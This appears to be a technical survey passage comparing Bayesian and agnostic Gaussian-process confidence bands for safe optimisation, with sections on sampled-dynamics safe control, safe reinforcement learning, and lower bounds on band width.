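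The shortcut can fail even with more data. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, studied it in the coefficient model, choosing $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood. They constructed fixed functions for which coverage tends to 0 along a sequence of sample sizes, even if the user enlarges the ball by any constant factor. These functions have long runs of zero coefficients followed by nonzero ones. At certain sample sizes, the data are informative only about the coefficients up to the end of such a run. The function then looks smoother than it is, so the estimated $\alpha$ is too large and the ball is too small. The clinical analogue is a comfort curve that looks smooth at the resolution of the readings but has a narrow dip between them.

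Szabó and colleagues also identified functions for which the method works. Their "polished tail" condition requires that, for every $N$ from some point on,

$$\sum_{i \ge N}\theta_i^2 \;\le\; L_0\sum_{i=N}^{\rho N}\theta_i^2,$$

with fixed constants $L_0$ and $\rho \ge 2$. In words, the fine detail that the data cannot yet show must not be much larger than the detail just beyond the current resolution. If the user enlarges the ball by a suitable constant, coverage tends to 1 uniformly over all functions that satisfy the condition with the same constants. Almost every draw from any of the priors satisfies it from some $N$ on, so someone who believes one of these priors has already accepted it. For a user who does not, the condition is a substantive assumption about detail that nobody has observed.

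Estimating the overall scale of the prior gives partial protection against a misspecified prior. Karvonen (2021), in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model*, considered exact readings of a function drawn from a Matérn-type GP with smoothness $\nu_0$ when the user assumes smoothness $\nu \ge \nu_0$. On a continuous domain, these two priors put all their probability on disjoint sets of functions whenever $\nu \ne \nu_0$, so no finite $M$ links the true failure rate to the stated one. Karvonen proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the prior variance grows on average like $N^{2(\nu-\nu_0)/d}$, where $N$ is the number of readings and $d$ is the dimension. The posterior variance would otherwise shrink too fast, and this growth makes it shrink at the correct rate on average.

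The correct rate does not ensure a correct multiplier at any given $N$, because the constants are unknown. The theorem also requires readings spread evenly over the whole domain, which a safe algorithm cannot collect because it must stay inside the region it has already certified.

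## How functions drawn from the prior relate to the agnostic class

With the usual kernels, functions drawn from the prior almost surely lie outside the agnostic class, but they come arbitrarily close to every function in it. Recent methods for safe control use this closeness by drawing many candidate functions from a GP and accepting only plans that are safe for all of them.

### Why a draw has infinite norm

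On a closed and bounded domain, a continuous kernel splits into a sum of simpler functions:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\psi_i(x)\,\psi_i(x').$$

The eigenfunctions $\psi_i$ are orthonormal, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are positive. If there are infinitely many eigenvalues, they fall towards zero. For many kernels the $\psi_i$ are waves of rising frequency. Kanagawa and colleagues show that members of the RKHS and draws from the GP are both sums of the same building blocks, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\psi_i$, and differ only in their coefficients:

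$$f = \sum_i a_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\psi_i \quad\text{with}\quad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 < \infty,$$
$$g = \sum_i Z_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\psi_i \quad\text{with independent standard normal } Z_i.$$

The squared norm of the draw $g$ would be the sum $Z_1^2 + Z_2^2 + \dots$, whose terms each average 1. The first $m$ terms therefore add up to about $m$, and the full sum is infinite. This argument applies only when there are infinitely many terms. In the film test, the kernel has only 20 features, so every draw has a finite norm.

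Kanagawa and colleagues caution that the growing average does not by itself prove that $g$ lies outside the RKHS, because the partial sums converge to $g$ in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. A proof by contradiction avoids this problem. If a continuous draw $g$ belonged to the RKHS, its coefficients would be $a_i = \lambda_i^{-1/2}\int g\,\psi_i$. These coefficients equal the $Z_i$, so the sum of the $Z_i^2$ would have to be finite, which has probability zero.

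Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, with kernel $\min(x,x')$, illustrates the divergence. Its RKHS consists of functions that start at 0, and the squared norm is $\int f'(x)^2\,dx$. If we join the values of a draw at $n$ evenly spaced points with straight lines, each step has variance $1/n$. Each line segment then has an average squared slope of $n$ and covers a length of $1/n$, so it adds 1 to the integral on average. The squared norm of this curve therefore averages $n$, which grows without limit as the points get closer together.

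A smooth draw can still lie outside the RKHS. Draws from a squared-exponential prior, for example, are infinitely differentiable, but they contain more fine detail than functions in that kernel's RKHS can have.

### The zero-one law

Emanuel Parzen stated this result without proof, and Gopinath Kallianpur and Raoul Le Page later proved it, as Karvonen and Sørensen (2026) recount in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*. It led Michael Driscoll to ask in 1973 whether the RKHS of some other kernel $r$ contains the draws. Driscoll proved a zero-one law: the probability that a draw lies in a given RKHS is either 0 or 1. If $r$ has the same eigenfunctions as $k$ but eigenvalues $\rho_i$, the probability is 1 when

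$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho_i} < \infty,$$

and 0 otherwise. For $r = k$ every ratio is 1, so the sum diverges. Driscoll's proof assumed continuous draws, an assumption that Milan Lukić and Jay Beder later removed. Karvonen and Sørensen extended the law to Banach spaces, whose norm need not come from an inner product.

The law implies that, on a continuous domain, no norm bound in the prior's own RKHS holds for even 1% of draws, so a user of an agnostic theorem cannot choose a bound that covers most of them. This is why neither GP-UCB theorem is a special case of the other.

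A suitable larger space contains the draws. For the squared-exponential kernel, replacing each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i^\theta$ gives such a space for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, however close to 1, so these draws are only just outside the original RKHS. Draws from a Matérn prior with smoothness $\nu$ in $d$ dimensions lie in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu'$ if $\nu' < \nu - d/2$. If $\nu' = \nu - d/2$, the probability that a draw lies in that RKHS is 0. With $\nu = 3.5$ in three dimensions, the second kernel therefore needs a smoothness below 2.

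An agnostic theorem can cover the Bayesian case by this route, provided that the algorithm runs with the rougher kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues use a family of periodic kernels that serves as an example:

$$k_s(x,x') = 1 + 2\sum_{m=1}^\infty m^{-2s}\cos\big(2\pi m(x-x')\big).$$

Draws from the prior with $s=2$ lie in the RKHS for $s=1$, where their squared norm averages $1 + \pi^2/3 \approx 4.3$. At least 99% of them have norm at most 4.4. An agnostic theorem for the $s=1$ kernel with this norm bound and $\delta = 1\%$ therefore implies a failure probability of at most 2% under the $s=2$ prior.

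The drawback is a less informative model, because a rougher kernel constrains the function less between measurements. For the Matérn prior above, replacing $\nu=3.5$ with $\nu'=1.9$ raises the growth exponent of the information gain from 0.30 to 0.44.

### The norm of a draw on SafeOpt's grid

SafeOpt works on a finite set of settings, where every function drawn from the prior has a finite norm. The agnostic theorem could therefore cover these functions, but only with a large enough norm bound.

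On $n$ settings with an invertible kernel matrix $\mathbf{K}$, the squared norm of a function with values $\mathbf{f}$ is $\mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{f}$. A draw from the prior has the form $\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{K}^{1/2}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a vector of $n$ independent standard normals. Hence

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{K}^{1/2}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{K}^{1/2}\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2,$$

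which averages $n$. The kernel has dropped out, so the lengthscale makes no difference.

SafeOpt's synthetic test used functions drawn from the prior on a 50 by 50 grid. The squared norm of these draws averages 2,500 with a standard deviation of 71, so nearly every draw has a norm between 48 and 52. A norm bound of 51.7 covers 99% of draws, while a bound of 10 excludes practically all of them. On a 100 by 100 grid over the same square, the typical norm would be 100, and the increase would come from fine detail that is hard to detect from noisy readings.

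A norm bound this large makes the band much wider. In round 100 with $\delta = 0.01$, the Bayesian multiplier for 2,500 settings is 6.7, while the agnostic multiplier is at least 51.7 before its noise term is added. Suppose the estimate at some setting is one prior standard deviation above the threshold, and the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's. Certifying the setting then takes one reading there with the Bayesian multiplier and, because of the norm bound alone, at least 27 with the agnostic one.

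On a finite grid, the agnostic theorem formally covers the Bayesian case, but only with a norm bound that grows with the number of grid points. If a user chose a bound of 2 or 10 because the function looked smooth, the theorem would cover almost no functions drawn from the prior.

### Draws come close to every function in the class

Although a draw from the GP almost surely lies outside the RKHS, it has a positive chance of staying within any given distance of any given member of the RKHS over the whole domain, which is the more useful fact. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely irrational, but it has a positive chance of landing within any given distance of any given fraction in that range.

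The size of this chance depends on two things. The first is the small-ball probability, the chance that a draw $g$ stays within $\epsilon$ of zero at every setting:

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)| < \epsilon \text{ for all } x\,\big] = e^{-\phi(\epsilon)}.$$

The number $\phi(\epsilon)$ is the small-ball exponent. An exponent of 3 means that about 5% of draws stay within the tolerance $\epsilon$ of zero. The exponent rises as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and faster for rough kernels.

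The second is the norm of the target function. For any $f$ in the RKHS, the shift inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)| < \epsilon \text{ for all } x\,\big] \;\ge\; e^{-\|f\|_k^2/2}\,e^{-\phi(\epsilon)}.$$

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) takes this inequality from van der Vaart and van Zanten. The printed lemma omits the square on the norm, but the proof uses the squared form above.

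The inequality follows from the shape of the normal density. At a single setting with prior variance 1, the density at $z + a$ equals the density at $z$ times $e^{-az}e^{-a^2/2}$. An interval centred at zero contains $-z$ whenever it contains $z$, and the average of $e^{-az}$ and $e^{az}$ is at least 1. Moving the centre of the interval from 0 to $a$ therefore reduces its probability by a factor of at most $e^{a^2/2}$. For example, a standard normal variable lies within 0.5 of zero with probability 38% and within 0.5 of 2 with probability 6.1%, which is above the inequality's lower bound of 5.2%.

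For a whole function, the same argument applies to every coefficient, and the factors multiply to $e^{-\sum_i a_i^2/2}$. This product is positive because functions in the RKHS have a finite sum of squared coefficients.

A Bayesian guarantee does not become an agnostic one just because functions near the true one have positive prior probability. For a function of norm 3 and an exponent of 3, the inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.055% on the prior probability of the functions within $\epsilon$ of it, and a 99% Bayesian guarantee can hold even if the algorithm fails on every function in a group that small. But an algorithm that draws thousands of functions from the prior and protects against all of them will probably protect against one close to the true function.

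### How many draws are enough

Suppose that the true function has a norm of at most $B$. Each draw is within $\epsilon$ of it with probability at least $p = e^{-(B^2/2+\phi(\epsilon))}$. The draws are independent, so $N$ of them all miss with probability at most $(1-p)^N$. At least one is close enough, with probability $1-\delta$, if

$$N \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}.$$

This is the version that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the unknown function has several outputs, such as the next position and speed of a car, one draw has to be close in all of them. With $q$ outputs, the exponent in $p$ becomes $q$ times as large. For $\delta = 0.01$ and a small-ball exponent of 3, the required numbers are as follows:

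| Norm bound | Draws needed, one output | Draws needed, two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8,300 | 15 million |
| 10 | $5\times 10^{23}$ | $5\times 10^{46}$ |

Lowering the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the numbers, but the norm bound $B$ has a much larger effect because its square appears in an exponent. In a confidence band, $B$ is only one term of a sum in the multiplier, so overstating it by a factor of three widens the band by at most a factor of three.

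The bound on the number of draws also grows quickly as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks. Prajapat and colleagues show that for the Matérn kernel, the number of draws is at most of order $\exp\!\big(C\epsilon^{-d/\nu}\big)$, where $C$ is a constant. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound is $\exp\!\big(C(\log(1/\epsilon))^{d+1}\big)$, which grows more slowly.

The formula can be pessimistic because it uses the whole norm of the true function, and part of that norm may come from detail smaller than $\epsilon$. If a function with a much smaller norm lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the true function, then any draw within $\epsilon/2$ of that simpler function is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

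### Safe control with sampled dynamics

Prajapat and colleagues use this result to control a machine whose equations of motion are partly known from physics. The unknown part is a fixed function in an RKHS with a known norm bound. Their controller draws $N$ functions from the GP posterior and simulates the machine's motion under each one. It places a safety margin around every simulated path to account for the tolerance $\epsilon$ and bounded disturbances. If one of the draws is within $\epsilon$ of the true function, the machine's real path stays within the margin around that draw's path. Since it is unknown which draw this is, the controller only accepts plans that keep every path and its margin within the constraints.

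Because the draws come from the posterior, the formula replaces $B^2/2$ with an upper bound on half the squared distance between the true function and the posterior mean, measured in the norm of the posterior kernel. The user can compute this term from the data and the norm bound, and it is valid with probability $1-\delta/2$. The remaining $\delta/2$ covers the chance that every draw misses.

The guarantee is agnostic, even though the method draws functions from a GP. Its probability is taken over the noise in the data and the computer's random draws. Prajapat and colleagues contrast this with the scenario approach, an older technique that also checks constraints on random samples. The scenario approach assumes that the true system comes from the same distribution as the samples, so its guarantee concerns a typical system rather than a particular one.

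A confidence band could also bound the machine's future path, but the usual method gives a looser bound than necessary. It treats each time step separately, so the worst case may put the unknown function at the top of the band in one step and at the bottom in the next, even if the machine has barely moved. A sampled function has one value at each state, which rules out such combinations.

The difference was large in a simulation of a car making an evasive lane change. The model learned the unknown part of the car's motion from 45 noise-free readings, and $\delta$ was 1%. An earlier band-based method produced regions that grew exponentially, becoming extremely large by 14 time steps and too large to compute at longer horizons. The sampling method covered all 51 steps, about three seconds of driving. Prajapat and colleagues tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws and calculated the tolerance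 for each. More draws gave a smaller tolerance and a tighter region, and with enough of them the region fitted within the track.

Their second test used closed-loop control to bring a simulated pendulum to rest upright without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity. At every step, the controller planned ahead and applied only the first input of the plan. It also discarded draws that the pendulum's observed motion contradicted, using a rule that never discards a draw within $\epsilon$ of the truth. With 36 training points, a tolerance of 0.002 and $\delta = 0.1\%$, the calculation required only 70 draws, and the controller met every constraint. So few draws are enough only if each has roughly a one in ten chance of being close to the truth, which is plausible after 36 readings of a function with two inputs. One planning iteration took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the pendulum's time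 step, so the controller would have to be faster to run on a real pendulum of this kind.

In both tests, however, Prajapat and colleagues estimated one input to the formula, the small-ball probability, by drawing functions from the posterior and counting how many stayed within $\epsilon$ of its mean. A strict guarantee needs a proven lower bound on this probability, and the known bounds contain constants with no stated value. Counting also works only when such draws are common enough to observe, and no experiment can measure a rate of one in $10^{23}$.

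### Safe reinforcement learning with sampled dynamics

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying it out over many episodes. Vignola and colleagues apply the sampling idea to this setting in their algorithm SBSRL. They assume that the true dynamics differ from a known prior model by a function with bounded RKHS norm in each state variable. They also assume that the noise is normal with known variance, and that at least one policy is already known to be safe from the prior model and the norm bound.

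SBSRL draws its functions from the prior once, before the first episode, and clips them to the latest agnostic confidence band after every episode. As long as the band contains the true dynamics, clipping can only move a draw closer to them. The next policy must keep the expected cost under every clipped draw below the budget, minus a margin for the tolerance. Each policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough, and SBSRL stops when no safe policy does so.

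With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the budget. One $\delta$ accounts for possible failure of the band and the other for possible failure of the draws. Vignola and colleagues note that safety alone doesn't require the repeated clipping, only an initial clip to the limits that the norm bound implies. Without the later clips, the failure probability would be just $\delta$, and it would come only from the computer's draws before the first episode, not from the noise. But the algorithm would never become less cautious as it learned.

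Safety is a weaker requirement here than in SafeOpt, because the expected cost averages over the starting state and the noise within an episode. If a collision has a cost of 10 and the budget is 1, a policy that collides in 10% of episodes counts as safe.

The theorem demands a very small tolerance. For an episode of $T$ steps with $q$ state variables, costs of at most $C_{\max}$ per step and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the margin is

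$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{q}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

With one state variable, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, $\sigma = 0.1$ and an initial safe policy that stays 1 below the budget, the tolerance has to be less than $10^{-5}$. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a draw comes that close to zero at a single setting is 8 in a million. Even if the prior model were exactly right, so that $B$ could be 0, the formula would require more than half a million draws. A small-ball exponent of 3, as in the table above, would be impossible.

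Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their simulations with GP models, to match the amount of computation used by an earlier algorithm, ActSafe. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible performance. A version that ignored uncertainty by enforcing the constraint only for the posterior mean broke it in both tasks.

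These results do not test the theorem's 99% guarantee. Thirty draws meet the requirement for $\delta = 0.01$ only if each has at least a 14% chance of being close to the truth. With one output, this requires a norm bound below 2 even if the small-ball exponent is zero. With a norm bound of 3 and an exponent of 3, the guarantee for 30 draws falls from 99% to 1.6%. The theorem also does not cover the faster scheme used in the main experiments, which samples each step of a simulated path separately rather than following one function throughout. Finally, the planner used fixed penalties to discourage constraint violations but did not strictly enforce the constraints.

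Vignola and colleagues also compared the faster scheme with two that follow whole functions, and all three achieved similar rewards. The scheme that drew a new function from the posterior in every episode had small violations on the cart. The faster scheme and the version closest to the theory, which uses clipped draws from the prior, had none in either task. But five runs without a violation are too few to support a 99% safety rate, since they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

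For a real remote-controlled race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the GP with five neural networks trained on the same data. The car had to drive around a stack of tyres to a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact. They first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, then let the algorithm learn on the car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The reward rose above that of the initial policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

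No small-ball calculation applies to the version that uses five neural networks, which Vignola and colleagues state "does not inherit the GP theorems". The networks may all be wrong in the same way, especially in situations missing from the recorded data, and checking a plan against all five would not reveal the shared error.

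## How wide an agnostic confidence band has to be

The agnostic band of 2010 was far too wide to use. In the running example (1,000 settings, round 100, norm bound 10, information gain 10), its multiplier is about 1,530, compared with 6.5 for the Bayesian band. Later proofs reduced the agnostic multiplier to about 15. The norm bound contributes 10 of this, and the rest is a noise term that grows with the information gain. Until 2026, nobody knew whether a better proof could remove that growth.

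### From 1,530 to 15

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis contains a little-noticed result that implies a narrower band than the one used in most later papers on safe algorithms, which comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan. Fiedler and colleagues point this out and compare the formulas. Justin Whitehouse, Aaditya Ramdas and Steven Wu rediscovered the thesis's bound in 2023.

In the formulas below, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance that the user enters into the posterior. The actual noise is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$, which equals the standard deviation when the noise is normal. In the example, both $\sigma$ and $R$ are 1.

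| Source | Multiplier | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, 2010 | $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)}$ | 1,530 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, 2012 | $B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\det(\mathbf{I}+\sigma^{-2}\mathbf{K}_t)}$ | at most 15.4 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017 | $B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$ | 15.6 |
| Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021 | $B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\det\left(\frac{s}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{K}_t+s\,\mathbf{I}\right)}$, with $s=\max(1,\sigma^2)$ | at most 15.4 |

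The 2017 formula uses the largest information gain that any choice of settings could produce. The two formulas with a determinant use the information from the settings actually tried, which the algorithm can compute as it goes. If all 99 earlier readings were taken at one setting, both of these formulas give 13.7.

The 2021 formula agrees with the thesis's when $\sigma^2 \le 1$. For larger values, it has an extra $t\log\sigma^2$ under the root. With $\sigma^2 = 2$, this term adds 69 under the root after 100 readings, although Fiedler and colleagues consider the difference negligible in practice.

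### How a betting argument removed the constants

The proof first separates the noise from everything else. Let $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ be the vector of noise values so far. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, with certainty and for every $x$ at once,

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \Big(B + \frac{\sqrt{N_t}}{\sigma}\Big)\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad N_t = \boldsymbol\varepsilon^\top \mathbf{K}_t(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\boldsymbol\varepsilon.$$

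The number $N_t$ measures the part of the noise that the regression can fit as if it were a function. If all $t$ readings are at one setting with $k(x,x)=1$, then $N_t$ is the square of the sum of the noise values, divided by $t+\sigma^2$. The noise is called self-normalised because this divisor grows with the number of readings, as the sum does.

To bound $N_t$, imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on the noise. The gambler picks a function $h$ in advance, and each reading multiplies the stake by

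$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{h(x_i)\,\varepsilon_i}{R}-\frac{h(x_i)^2}{2}\Big).$$

Sub-Gaussian noise makes the average of this factor at most 1, given the past, so the game is never favourable to the gambler. This holds however the learning algorithm uses earlier readings to choose $x_i$, because it has to commit to $x_i$ before the new noise arrives.

Now let the gambler divide the coin among all functions $h$ in the proportions of a GP with kernel $k/\sigma^2$. The total wealth has a closed form:

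$$W_t = \det(\mathbf{I}+\sigma^{-2}\mathbf{K}_t)^{-1/2}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{N_t}{2R^2}\Big).$$

In a game that is never favourable, the probability that one coin ever grows to $1/\delta$ coins is at most $\delta$ (Ville's inequality). So $W_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Solving this bound for $N_t$ and substituting into the first inequality gives the thesis's multiplier.

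This argument needs no union bound over settings or rounds, and no induction on earlier errors like the one that produced the factor of 300. It also allows normally distributed noise, which the 2010 theorem excluded. The GP only determines how the bets are spread, so the proof assumes nothing about how $f$ was generated. Vakili and colleagues trace the method's use in this field to a 2011 bound for linear models by Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári, which Chowdhury and Gopalan extended to kernels.

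A band with a smaller multiplier can be wider, because the width also depends on the posterior standard deviation. The thesis's bound holds for any $\sigma^2$ that the user fixes beforehand, even one far from the true noise variance. After 99 readings at one setting, $\sigma^2 = 1$ gives a multiplier of 13.7 and a band that extends 1.37 on either side of the estimate there. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the multiplier rises to 53, but the posterior standard deviation falls by a factor of ten, so the band extends only 0.53.

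At a neighbouring setting with a kernel value of 0.9, the same change widens the band from 6.1 to 23 on either side. SafeOpt can avoid using this wider band by certifying the neighbour from the measured setting. With $B = 10$, the function changes by at most 4.5 between the two settings, so the total allowance is 5.0, which is smaller than both 6.1 and 23.

### What it costs to choose settings as one goes

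The noise term would not grow with the information gain if the experimenter fixed all settings in advance. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, prove this by splitting the posterior variance into two parts:

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = \max_{\|g\|_k\le 1}\Big(g(x)-\sum_i w_i(x)\,g(x_i)\Big)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i w_i(x)^2,$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the weight of the $i$-th reading in the estimate at $x$. The first part is the largest squared error that exact readings would leave for a function of norm 1. The second is the effect of noise.

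If the settings do not depend on the noise, neither do the weights, and the multiplier for one side of the band at one setting is $B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$. For a single round of the example, a union bound over both sides and all 1,000 settings gives a multiplier of 14.9. This is only slightly smaller than the thesis's 15.4, because the information gain in the example is only 10. With an information gain of 1,000, the thesis's multiplier could be as high as 55, while the multiplier for settings fixed in advance would still be 14.9.

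A stimulator with many contacts shows why adaptive choices require a wider band. Suppose the effects of $m$ contacts add up when they all fire together, every true effect is zero, and each reading has an error of +1 or −1. The clinician tests each contact separately with the stopping rule from the earlier example (stop if the first reading is +1, otherwise take a second and average the two), which makes each estimate 0.25 too high on average.

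The errors for all $m$ contacts add up to $0.25m$ on average. A model with a wide prior assigns a variance of 1 to a contact with one reading and 1/2 to a contact with two, so its standard deviation for the total is only about $0.87\sqrt{m}$. The estimate is therefore too high by about $0.29\sqrt{m}$ of the model's standard deviations, which is 2.9 for 100 contacts and 29 for 10,000. The errors are all biased upward, so they accumulate instead of partly cancelling as independent errors would. Since the information gain grows in proportion to $m$, a valid multiplier has to grow in proportion to the square root of the information gain.

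The stopping rule causes this bias only because, for this function, noise affects how many readings the clinician takes. If every contact had an effect of 5, the readings would be 4 or 6, the clinician would always take two, and the bias would vanish. A function drawn from a wide prior will rarely have values that produce the bias at many contacts at once, but an agnostic band has to cover the functions that do.

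An algorithm can still choose its settings one at a time without creating this problem. Vakili and colleagues analyse a method that always measures where the posterior variance is largest. The variance does not depend on the readings, so the experimenter could list all the settings beforehand. After $N$ trials, the loss at the recommended setting is at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$ in earlier analyses.

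A safe algorithm cannot follow this method over the whole domain, because its safe set depends on the readings. It could instead work in batches, keeping the safe set fixed during each batch and measuring where the variance is largest within that set. At the end of a batch, it would compute a band from that batch's readings alone and intersect it with the earlier bands. Given the earlier batches, the settings within a batch do not depend on that batch's noise, so the band for fixed settings applies. However, no single estimate would use all the data.

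### A lower limit for general-purpose bands

In 2021, Vakili and colleagues posed the width of the adaptive band as an open problem. They expected that a term of order $\sqrt{d\log n}$, where $d$ is the dimension and $n$ the number of readings, could replace the square root of the information gain.

Tor Lattimore found evidence against this in 2023, in a continuous-time version of the problem. Hu and Simchi-Levi explain that his evidence did not settle the original question because his domain grows with $n$ and the large error occurs in a direction that does not correspond to any setting. Koulik Khamaru and colleagues proved a bound in discrete time the same year, but only for linear models with a fixed number of dimensions. In that case the information gain grows only like $d\log n$, so the conjectured and existing rates coincide.

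Hu and Simchi-Levi settled the question in November 2026. Their kernel has two inputs and is the sum of a linear kernel in the first and a periodic kernel in the second. The true function is a straight line with norm $B$, and the noise is normal. They construct a rule for choosing settings such that, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one point named in advance is at least a constant times

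$$\Big(B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{\gamma_n}\Big)\,\sigma_n(x).$$

The thesis's multiplier therefore has the best possible growth rate for this kernel. In one version of the construction, $\gamma_n$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so the noise term grows tenfold between round 100 and round 1,000,000.

This rules out a much narrower band that holds for every kernel and every way of choosing settings. Whether such a band holds for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, which most applications use, remains open. The harmful rule is also a worst case fitted to a known function, whereas SafeOpt follows its own rule on an unknown one. A proof that used the details of SafeOpt's rule might justify a narrower band.

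### A claim that normal noise closes the gap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Improved Regret Bounds in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise*, claim to have removed the information-gain term for GP-UCB by assuming normal noise. For a finite domain, their multiplier is

$$B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\,\delta}}.$$

With $R=\sigma$, this is the norm bound plus the Bayesian multiplier. In the running example it equals 16.5, slightly more than the thesis's 15.4, so the claim would help only when the information gain is larger.

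The proof treats the noise in the estimate, $\sum_i w_i(x)\varepsilon_i$, as normal with mean zero, which is correct if the weights are fixed. Under GP-UCB, the weights depend on the settings, which depend on earlier noise, so the sum can have a nonzero mean, as it did for the stimulator's contacts. Assuming normal noise does not fix this, because the lower bound of Hu and Simchi-Levi also uses normal noise. The proof is valid for settings fixed in advance, where its result matches the earlier result of Vakili and colleagues. The regret that Wang and colleagues claim for GP-UCB may still be correct for common kernels, but their argument does not prove it.

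Their basic theorem is also pointwise, meaning it covers one setting and one round, both chosen before the data arrive. A safe algorithm needs a stronger guarantee, even when the measurements follow a fixed plan. Suppose comfort is exactly 0 at 1,000 unrelated settings, the prior is wide, and the clinician measures each setting once. A function that is zero everywhere has norm 0, so $B$ can be negligible, and the pointwise multiplier for $\delta = 0.01$ is 3.03. At any one setting, the lower edge of the band exceeds the true value with probability about 0.1%. But if the clinician then picks the setting with the highest lower edge, that edge exceeds the true value in 70% of cases.

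A union bound over all settings fixes this, which is why the formula above contains $|D|$. Wang and colleagues also state a version without $|D|$ that covers only the settings the algorithm tries. Such a version holds in the Bayesian case, but its proof does not work for a fixed function.

### The best regret known in each setting

Algorithms that use bands for fixed settings have reached the best possible growth rate of agnostic regret. The first was SupKernelUCB, published by Michal Valko and colleagues in 2013. It sorts its readings into stages so that the noise within a stage is independent of the choice of settings. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound of Ma and Scarlett. The standard proof for GP-UCB gives no useful bound for some Matérn kernels, but Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu proved that GP-UCB's regret grows more slowly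 than $T$ for the whole Matérn family if $\sigma^2$ increases with the planned number of rounds.

The best Bayesian rate is lower. Iwazaki's regret bound of about $\sqrt{T}$ for GP-UCB holds for Matérn kernels with $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$, which in three dimensions means $\nu \ge 3$. For the squared-exponential kernel, the two settings differ only by logarithmic factors. Iwazaki's bound is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, whereas every agnostic algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}(\log T)^{d/2}$ on some function, or $\sqrt{T}(\log T)^3$ in six dimensions.

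Iwazaki's Bayesian bound contains constants that depend on the drawn function, such as how far its highest peak rises above the second highest. Nobody knows how fast these constants grow as the failure probability shrinks, so the theorem gives no bound on the average regret over the prior. It is also uncertain whether $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate, since Vakili and colleagues knew of a Bayesian lower bound only for functions of one variable.

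Thompson sampling shows how an average can hide bad cases. In each round, it draws a function from the posterior and tries the setting where that function is highest. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* proves a rate of about $\sqrt{T}$ for it under a looser condition on Matérn kernels. The paper also constructs an example with two settings whose values have a prior correlation of 1/2. Suppose both values are far above the prior mean, the second is better by at least 1, and the algorithm has measured only the first. The model then estimates the second value at about half the first, so Thompson sampling hardly ever tries the better setting.

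In this example, the regret is at least $T/2$ with probability at least $c/T^{17}$, for some constant $c$. This hardly affects the Bayesian average, but performance is usually poor for the particular functions involved.

### Exact readings

Without noise, the comparison between the two bands can reverse, because the agnostic multiplier stays at $B$. If the norm bound is right, the band cannot fail, so an algorithm that stays within its safe set never runs an unsafe trial.

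The Bayesian band has to keep widening even when the readings are exact, because the value at an untried setting is normally distributed given the data, and a normal variable is unbounded. If every trial takes place at a setting whose estimate is exactly four posterior standard deviations above the threshold, each trial has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being unsafe, and the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 22,000 is about 50%. To keep the overall failure probability below a fixed level forever, the band must use a multiplier on the posterior standard deviation that grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log t}$.

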